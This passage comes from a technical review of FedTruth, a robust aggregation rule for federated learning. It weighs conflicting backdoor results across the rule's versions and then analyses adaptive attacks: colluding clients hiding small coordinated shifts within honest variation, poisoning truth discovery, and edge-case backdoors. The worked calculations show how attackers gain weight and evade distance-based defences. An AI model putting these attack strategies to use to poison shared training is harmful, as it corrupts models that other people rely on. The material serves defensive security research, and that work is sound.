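In the conference version, FedTruth clearly beats FedAvg under PGD. In the March preprint, FedAvg does better, and the two variants of FedTruth were the only methods whose backdoor accuracy exceeded 40% after round 70. Plain FedTruth was also the only method to exceed 60% under the basic distributed attack. The March results would mean that FedTruth made two of the three basic attacks more effective.

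The earlier calculations showed that this is possible in principle, since a robust rule can give extra weight to attackers who resemble one another. Ebron and colleagues suggest instead that joining all the layers into one vector hides a stealthy attack. In their small network, about 95% of the parameters belong to one fully connected layer, so small changes elsewhere could have little effect on the total distance. FedTruth-layer did better under the basic distributed attack, which fits this explanation, but it did no better under basic or boosted PGD.

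In the March preprint, boosting the distributed attack helped FedTruth remove the backdoor, but FedAvg failed to remove it. Under constrain-and-scale, FedTruth's backdoor accuracy rose back above 40%, as did that of FedAvg, the median and the trimmed mean. FedTruth-layer, Krum and FLTrust removed the backdoor.

### What might explain the conflicts

A change of distance measure would explain part of the pattern, the high figures in March and the low ones at the conference, if the March comparison used Euclidean distance and the conference version used cosine distance. In the June preprint, Ebron and colleagues use cosine distance for the backdoor tests, and the distributed and PGD backdoors both fail. With Euclidean distance, the basic forms of both attacks succeed almost every time in the same preprint.

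This doesn't account for the results on the boosted edge-case attack, where FedTruth's backdoor accuracy was below 5% in the March comparison but in June was 20% with Euclidean distance and 60% with cosine distance. The explanation also doesn't fit the March preprint's comparison of distance measures, in which all five brought the basic PGD backdoor below 5%. If that result is right, no choice among the five could have produced the 40% reported elsewhere in the same preprint. The attacks or the code may have changed between experiments without a matching change in the text. Variation between single runs could also have contributed.

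The June figures are the most useful of the three sets because they are the latest and are reported with the distance measure used. They don't support a general claim that FedTruth removes backdoors, since the boosted edge-case attack still succeeds on 60% of the attacker's images. The configuration that produced them also fails against ordinary boosting and random noise.

The criteria for success also vary. In the March preprint, Ebron and colleagues judge the basic distributed attack by whether backdoor accuracy exceeds 60% after round 60. The threshold is 40% after round 70 for PGD and 40% after round 50 for the edge-case attack. A street-sign classifier that responded to an attacker's trigger 35% of the time would pass all three tests but would still be unsafe to use.

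A low backdoor accuracy is also hard to interpret because the backdoor comparisons all have three attackers and include no attack-free run as a baseline. Even without an attack, a model might give some of the Swedish digits the attacker's chosen label because they look similar. FLTrust and FedAvg both ended at about 20% under the conference version's edge-case attack, which could reflect a weak backdoor or ordinary misclassification of unfamiliar digits.

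### Effects on the main task

A defence can also keep a backdoor out by preventing the model from learning much. In the March preprint, Krum and FLAME failed to learn the main task under both the basic distributed attack and basic PGD, so Ebron and colleagues reasonably exclude the two defences' backdoor figures for those attacks. They suspect the cause was either the number of colluding attackers or the skewed data. The skew alone can't explain the failure, because both defences learned the main task under the basic edge-case attack with equally skewed data. Krum may have been choosing the attackers' updates. If three attackers train towards the same trigger while honest clients train on different digits, the attackers' updates can form the tightest group, and a model built from updates trained on poisoned images would learn little about ordinary ones.

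In the March preprint, FedTruth learned more slowly under the boosted and constrain-and-scale forms of the distributed attack. Under PGD with constrain-and-scale, its main-task accuracy ended at around 60%. That is very poor for MNIST, on which RobustFed reports 99.3% for FedAvg without attackers, though Ebron and colleagues describe it as a slight decrease. In the conference version, main-task accuracy was at least 80% under the distributed attack and about 90% under the edge-case attack.

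All the backdoor comparisons in the conference version and the March preprint use MNIST, so the ResNet-18 results apply only to Byzantine attacks. This is a serious gap, because results on digits may not hold for photographs. In Huang and colleagues' tests, for example, RFA almost stopped the distributed backdoor on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10.

### Independent tests and related methods

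No independent test of FedTruth is known. All three FedTruth authors also worked on the evaluation of FRECA, which builds on FedTruth's weights. The best outside evidence therefore comes from tests of RFA, the method most similar to FedTruth. They suggest strong protection against extreme updates and uneven protection against backdoors, much like FedTruth's own results with Euclidean distance.

*Federated Learning Resilient to Byzantine Attacks and Data Heterogeneity*, by Zuo, Yan and colleagues, develops the geometric median further in a method called RAGA, which lets clients vary the number of local training steps. Most earlier convergence proofs assume either that client data have the same distribution or that the loss function is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped, and client data usually differ, so a theory without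 these assumptions would be closer to FedTruth's intended use. Proving convergence would still not rule out a backdoor, because a model can converge with one in it.

Obioma and colleagues make a similar distinction in their paper on the defence FeRA. They write that the median and the geometric median are provably robust against attacks that simply degrade the model, but less effective against backdoors. An attacker can give a malicious update a normal length and still preserve the backdoor. Their tests cover three network architectures, and they have published their code.

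They also describe newer attacks that the FedTruth tests don't include. In Neurotoxin, the attacker places the backdoor in parameters that change slowly during training, so that later honest updates are less likely to erase it. In IBA, the attacker learns the trigger by optimisation instead of using a fixed pattern, which makes it harder to see in an image. Neurotoxin is relevant because attackers take part in every round of FedTruth's tests, so the results show whether a backdoor is present at the end of an ongoing attack, but not how long it would last after the attackers left.

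An independent comparison would take less work now than when the FedTruth preprint first appeared. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library with ready-made robust merging rules, attacks and ways to divide data unevenly between clients, and a user can describe a whole experiment in one configuration file. Three of the library's six authors, Guerraoui, Pinot and Stephan, also helped write the definition of robustness that FedTruth's theorem uses. FedTruth's loop takes only a few lines of code, so a researcher could add it to the library and test it and the geometric median against the same attacks, using several random seeds and each choice of weighting function and distance.

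### Larger models and language models

ResNet-18 is small by current standards, and FedTruth's published tests used only image classifiers. Language models, which can have billions of parameters, would present two practical problems.

FedTruth's server needs more memory than FedAvg's. FedAvg's server can add each update to a running total as it arrives and then delete it. FedTruth's server must keep every update until the loop stops, because it compares all of them with a new estimate in each pass. At four bytes per parameter, ten updates take up about 450 megabytes for ResNet-18 and would take up 280 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters.

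Developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to avoid training all the parameters of a language model. They leave each large matrix W unchanged and train two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is the change to W. Clients then send only B and A, which solves most of the memory problem but makes distances harder to interpret. In the simplest case, B and A are single numbers. Suppose one client sends B = 1 and A = 3, while another sends B = 3 and A = 1. Both updates change W by 3, but the Euclidean distance between them is 2.83. If the server averages B and A separately, it gets B = 2 and A = 2, which changes W by 4 instead of 3.

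FedTruth would therefore treat the two clients as disagreeing even though they agree completely, and its weighted average would be wrong even without an attacker. The server could compare the products BA instead, but these are as large as the original matrices, so much of the saving would be lost. Clients that start each round from the same B and A and train only briefly would differ less than in this example. A test on an actual language model would be needed to find out how much the problem matters in practice.

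## Whether the defence holds against attackers who know how it works

An adaptive attack is one tailored to a particular defence. Ebron and colleagues argue that FedTruth resists such attacks, but neither the conference version nor the 2025 preprints report testing it against one.

### The argument from a moving reference

Ebron and colleagues consider an attacker who wants a malicious model to be exactly as far from the server's reference as an honest model would be. This is easy if the reference is fixed and visible, because many models are the same distance from a given point. If the reference is (0, 0), for example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are both at distance 1. They argue that FedTruth's reference isn't constant, since the server estimates it afresh over several passes.

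FedTruth's estimation loop has no random element, so the same updates always produce the same estimate. An attacker who knows the distance measure and the weighting function lacks only the honest clients' updates. In FedTruth's threat model, attackers cannot see those updates, but they know the whole system and can collude. They can also compute honest-looking updates from their own data and run the same loop on them.

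Such a prediction can be fairly accurate. Suppose each honest update is a common part plus a random deviation of length r, and the deviations are at right angles to one another, as independent random vectors nearly are in a large model. If three attackers compute honest updates from their own data and average them, the result is about 0.69r from the average of the seven honest clients' updates, whereas a typical honest update is 0.93r from it. The prediction would be worse if the attackers' data were unlike everyone else's.

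A client can also work out past estimates. The server sends out each new global model, so a client that sees two in a row can subtract one from the other and divide by the learning rate.

FLTrust's reference also changes every round, because the server retrains it on the root dataset, so a changing reference is not in itself an obstacle to attackers. In FedTruth, attackers can also influence the reference through their own updates, whereas FLTrust's clients can neither see the root dataset nor influence the reference trained on it.

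The rest of the paper's discussion of adaptive attacks concerns the honest majority. Its evidence is the test in which four of ten clients boost their updates, an attack that doesn't exploit FedTruth's rule. Ebron and colleagues write in their introduction that adaptive attacks can "easily" bypass the trimmed mean and the median, but they don't run those attacks against FedTruth.

### Small shifts in a common direction

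Honest updates differ slightly in every parameter, and over hundreds of thousands of parameters these differences add up to a large distance. Colluding attackers can make one coordinated change that stays within that distance. Suppose honest values have a standard deviation of σ in each of 420,000 parameters, about the number in FedTruth's network for digits. A typical honest update is then √420,000 × σ ≈ 648σ from the average. An update that equals the average plus 0.5σ in every parameter is only 324σ away, so a rule based on distance ranks it as more trustworthy than the honest ones.

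The table applies this to the three colluders above. Each sends the average of their honest updates plus the same harmful change, which is at right angles to everything else. The figures show how much of the harmful change reaches the global update, in multiples of r. FedTruth uses 1/p and Euclidean distance, and Krum is set to allow for three attackers.

| Length of the harmful change | Simple average | FedTruth | Colluders' weight in FedTruth | Krum |
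|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 52% | 0.50 |
| 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 41% | 0.82 |
| 1.3 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 30% | 1.30 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.44 | 4% | 0 |

FedTruth protects the model only when the harmful change is longer than about 1.3r. For shorter changes, it does worse than no defence, because the colluders' updates coincide and lie near the centre. The effect is milder with −log p, which gives the colluders 33% of the weight in the second row. FedTruth still limits the damage in any one round, since no harmful change, however long, can shift the estimate by more than 0.44r. But colluders who stay as close to the common part as honest clients do (the second row) already shift it by three quarters of that maximum.

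The colluders also look like the best clients in the round. In the second row, each colluder's update is 0.63r from the final estimate, compared with 1.02r for an honest client's, and gets 13.7% of the weight instead of 8.4%. A server that built reputations from these weights, as Ebron and colleagues suggest, would expel honest clients first.

One such round does little harm, because the harmful part of the estimate is 0.34r, about the same as its chance error of 0.33r. Over many rounds, however, chance errors partly cancel, while harmful changes that always point the same way add up. After 100 rounds with a server learning rate of 1, the chance errors would total about 3.3r and the harmful changes 34r. This calculation ignores how the honest clients' updates respond. If the harmful changes reduce ordinary accuracy, those updates push the model back, so the damage may level off. They would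 probably do little to counter a backdoor that never affects the honest clients' own data.

### What such attacks did to earlier rules

In 2019, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed that colluding clients can get past defences such as Krum and the trimmed mean by keeping their updates within the normal variation of honest ones. With fewer than a quarter of the clients, the colluders cut the accuracy of image classifiers by as much as half, and they planted backdoors in the same way. The clients had iid data, which should have been the easier case for the defences.

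In 2020, Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong designed attacks against specific aggregation rules, one for Krum and another for the trimmed mean and median. The attackers tried to push the global model in the opposite direction to the one it would otherwise have taken, and both attacks substantially increased its error rate. The attacks also worked when the attackers knew only the data and models on their own devices, as FedTruth's threat model assumes, and used those to estimate what the honest clients would send.

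Such an attack needs only a small shift in each parameter, even when the server aggregates with the median. If the honest values of a parameter follow a normal distribution and three of ten clients report high values, the median rises by about 0.55 standard deviations on average, however high those reports are. This limit is small for one parameter, but the attackers can reach it in every parameter at once.

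Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) built distance limits into their attack. In one version, the malicious update is never farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other, so a rule that uses only distances has little basis for rejecting it. They reported accuracy losses 1.5 to 60 times as large as those from the strongest earlier attacks.

The closest evidence on the geometric median is Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, in which malicious clients copy an honest client's update. Under this attack, the geometric median was much less accurate than plain averaging. Because the copies match an honest update, no test of a single update could flag them. FedTruth with 1/p and Euclidean distance should be similarly vulnerable.

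Later work by Li, Sun and Zheng automates the design of the attack. The attacker learns to simulate the data distribution, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy suited to the server's merging rule. FedTruth would be easy to include in such a simulation because its loop is short and public.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of distributed backdoor attacks, examines whether their effect comes from splitting the trigger or from adding attackers. FedTruth's tests can't separate the two because all of its backdoor comparisons use three attackers. A test in which three attackers all use the same whole trigger would help separate them, and would also show whether FedTruth gives the attackers' updates more weight for being similar.

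### Poisoned truth discovery

Crowdsourcing researchers had studied attacks on truth discovery before FedTruth adopted it. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) attacked CRH, the method whose weights FedTruth reproduces with −log p, in *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems*. In their setting, workers choose among several answers to each question, and the attacker wants to change as many final answers as possible.

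In the attack Miao and colleagues describe, malicious workers agree with honest workers on questions where they can't change the result. This raises their weight, which they then use on questions where the vote is close. Miao and colleagues explain that the more obvious strategy, in which all malicious workers back the runner-up on every question, fails for two reasons. If the leading answer has 100 votes and the runner-up has two, a few extra votes change nothing, and the malicious workers lose weight by disagreeing with the majority.

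Miao and colleagues look for the best malicious answers by treating the attack as two nested optimisation problems. The outer problem chooses the answers, and the inner one runs truth discovery to predict the server's result. Because an answer either flips or doesn't, they replace that outcome with a smooth curve so that they can improve the attack gradually. They assume that the attacker knows every honest worker's answers.

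The same strategy works on FedTruth because each parameter plays the role of a question. In the first row of the table above, the colluders match the predicted average almost everywhere, get 52% of the weight, and use it to make one change. If they could see the honest updates, as Miao and colleagues assume, they would get 88%. The secrecy of the honest updates limits them, and the repeated estimation adds no further protection.

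*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that is even closer to FedTruth's setting, because the answers are continuous numbers. The attack targets a version of CRH that uses −log p with squared distances and a weighted average.

In one of their datasets, 38 workers rate the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100, with ten workers per document. When 10% of the workers were malicious (four added to the original 38, by their formula), the average error rose to 93.69. This is a squared distance, so it probably corresponds to about ten points on the scale, a noticeable shift but far from a reversal. They also attack a Bayesian method that estimates each worker's variance, and consider attackers who know only some of the honest answers.

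Fang and colleagues propose two defences. In the first, the server divides the workers into groups, takes the weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages. In the second, the server estimates each worker's influence on the result and removes suspicious workers before the final estimate. Both defences substantially reduced the errors. In rounds of ten workers, the grouping defence would have the same drawback as bucketing, because three attackers could contaminate most of the groups.

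Other truth discovery methods have the same weakness. *Attack under Disguise* (2018) applies a similar attack to the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates how often each worker confuses one answer with another. Tahmasebian's *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* describes adversaries who answer some tasks reliably to escape detection by the reliability model, then give wrong answers on the tasks they care about.

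Privacy protection may help attackers. *Disguised as Privacy* (2023) presents an attack on truth discovery in systems with differential privacy, where honest participants add random noise to hide their data and malicious participants disguise their changes as part of that noise. If clients in federated learning added noise to their updates, r would grow, and so would the largest harmful change an attacker could hide within it.

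### Why backdoors on rare inputs are hard to detect

*Attack of the Tails*, the 2020 paper by Wang, Sreenivasan and others that introduced the edge-case attack, gives theoretical reasons to expect that no defence will reliably keep such backdoors out. One result links backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. If a network has adversarial examples near the attacker's chosen inputs, a small change to its weights can make it give the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs without changing its output on the training data.

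A model with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose its output is the first weight times the first input number plus the second weight times the second, and the weights are (2, 3). Every ordinary input has zero as its second number, so the second weight doesn't affect its output. The ordinary input (1, 0) gives 2, and the rare input (1, 1) gives 5. If the attacker changes the weights to (2, −3), the rare input gives −1, but the output for every ordinary input stays the same, so no test on ordinary data can reveal the change.

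The proof assumes that the training inputs and the attacker's inputs are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Each input must therefore contain at least as many numbers as there are inputs. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so its raw images don't meet this condition. The theorem doesn't guarantee backdoors in such cases, but they may still be possible, as FedTruth's own edge-case results show.

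The other results concern detection. Wang, Sreenivasan and others prove that deciding whether a network has a backdoor is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with no known method that is fast in all cases. This is a worst-case result, so a practical test might still catch most real backdoors. They also construct a network whose backdoor occupies such a tiny region of the possible inputs that a gradient-guided search will almost certainly miss it. That result applies to a specially built network and inputs spread uniformly over the space.

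FedTruth doesn't test whether a model has a backdoor, so these results don't directly refute it. A rule can in principle limit attackers' influence without identifying them. The link with adversarial examples is more concerning, because it implies that a backdoor may require only a small change in the weights, and FedTruth handles small changes worst.

### Memory and checks on behaviour

A server that remembers earlier rounds is more likely to detect a persistent shift. If the same client takes part 25 times and its deviations are due to chance, their average shrinks to r/5 = 0.2r. A colluder's harmful change of 0.82r doesn't shrink, so it becomes about four times as large as a typical honest client's average deviation. Momentum also relies on averaging over rounds. But an honest client with unusual data also deviates in the same direction every time, and in a large population the server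 may rarely see a client twice. FedTruth's experiments couldn't have tested this approach, because Ebron and colleagues choose a new random set of compromised clients in each round.

Tahmasebian and colleagues offer a simpler check in RobustFed+, which drops clients whose reliability is unusually high or unusually low. In the idealised example above, all seven honest clients have the same score and the three colluders have a higher one. The gap is more than twice the standard deviation of the ten scores, so RobustFed+ would drop all three colluders. Attackers who knew about the check could make their updates less alike, but their updates would then get less weight. Combining several distance measures would also leave attackers fewer ways to avoid detection.

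The server can also examine how the clients' models behave. In *FedDefender* (2023), it feeds them synthetic inputs and compares their internal activations to find a model that reacts differently. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 10% without lowering the global model's accuracy, while clipping long updates gave no protection and lowered accuracy. However, the malicious client had to boost its update to plant a backdoor even in the undefended model, so the test involved a fairly conspicuous attacker.

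An attacker who knew about a behavioural check could train a model to pass it. This would be harder if the server drew new secret inputs after the clients had submitted their updates, because the check would then, unlike FedTruth's loop, depend on something attackers couldn't compute in advance. The check needs access to each client's model, so, like FedTruth, it conflicts with secure aggregation.

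### How many clients a real attacker controls

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr, Kairouz and Ramage (2022) object that much of this research assumes implausibly powerful attackers. They argue that when companies train models on millions of phones, an attacker could realistically compromise at most about 0.1% of the phones. They found that at such levels even simple defences, such as limiting the length of updates, were enough against attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy.

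In most of FedTruth's tests, 30% of clients are malicious, which would be 300,000 devices in a population of one million phones. If only 0.1% were malicious, there would be 1,000. A server sampling ten clients at random would then include an attacker in about one round in 100 and three or more in about one round in eight million, so the collusion that distorts FedTruth's weights would almost never occur.

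A lone attacker also gains nothing by disguising its update. If one of ten clients sends its own honest update plus a harmful change of 0.82r, FedTruth gives that client about 8% of the weight, slightly less than the 10% it would have in a simple average. FedTruth would be a reasonable precaution in this setting, though limiting the length of updates might work nearly as well with less computation.

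The objection is weaker for small groups. If ten hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 10% of the clients, and three that use the same compromised software are 30%. If anyone can register, an attacker can create fake clients instead of breaking into real ones. Shejwalkar and his co-authors also studied only attacks on overall accuracy. A backdoor can succeed without lowering accuracy, so their reassuring findings don't cover backdoor attacks, where FedTruth's own results are weakest.
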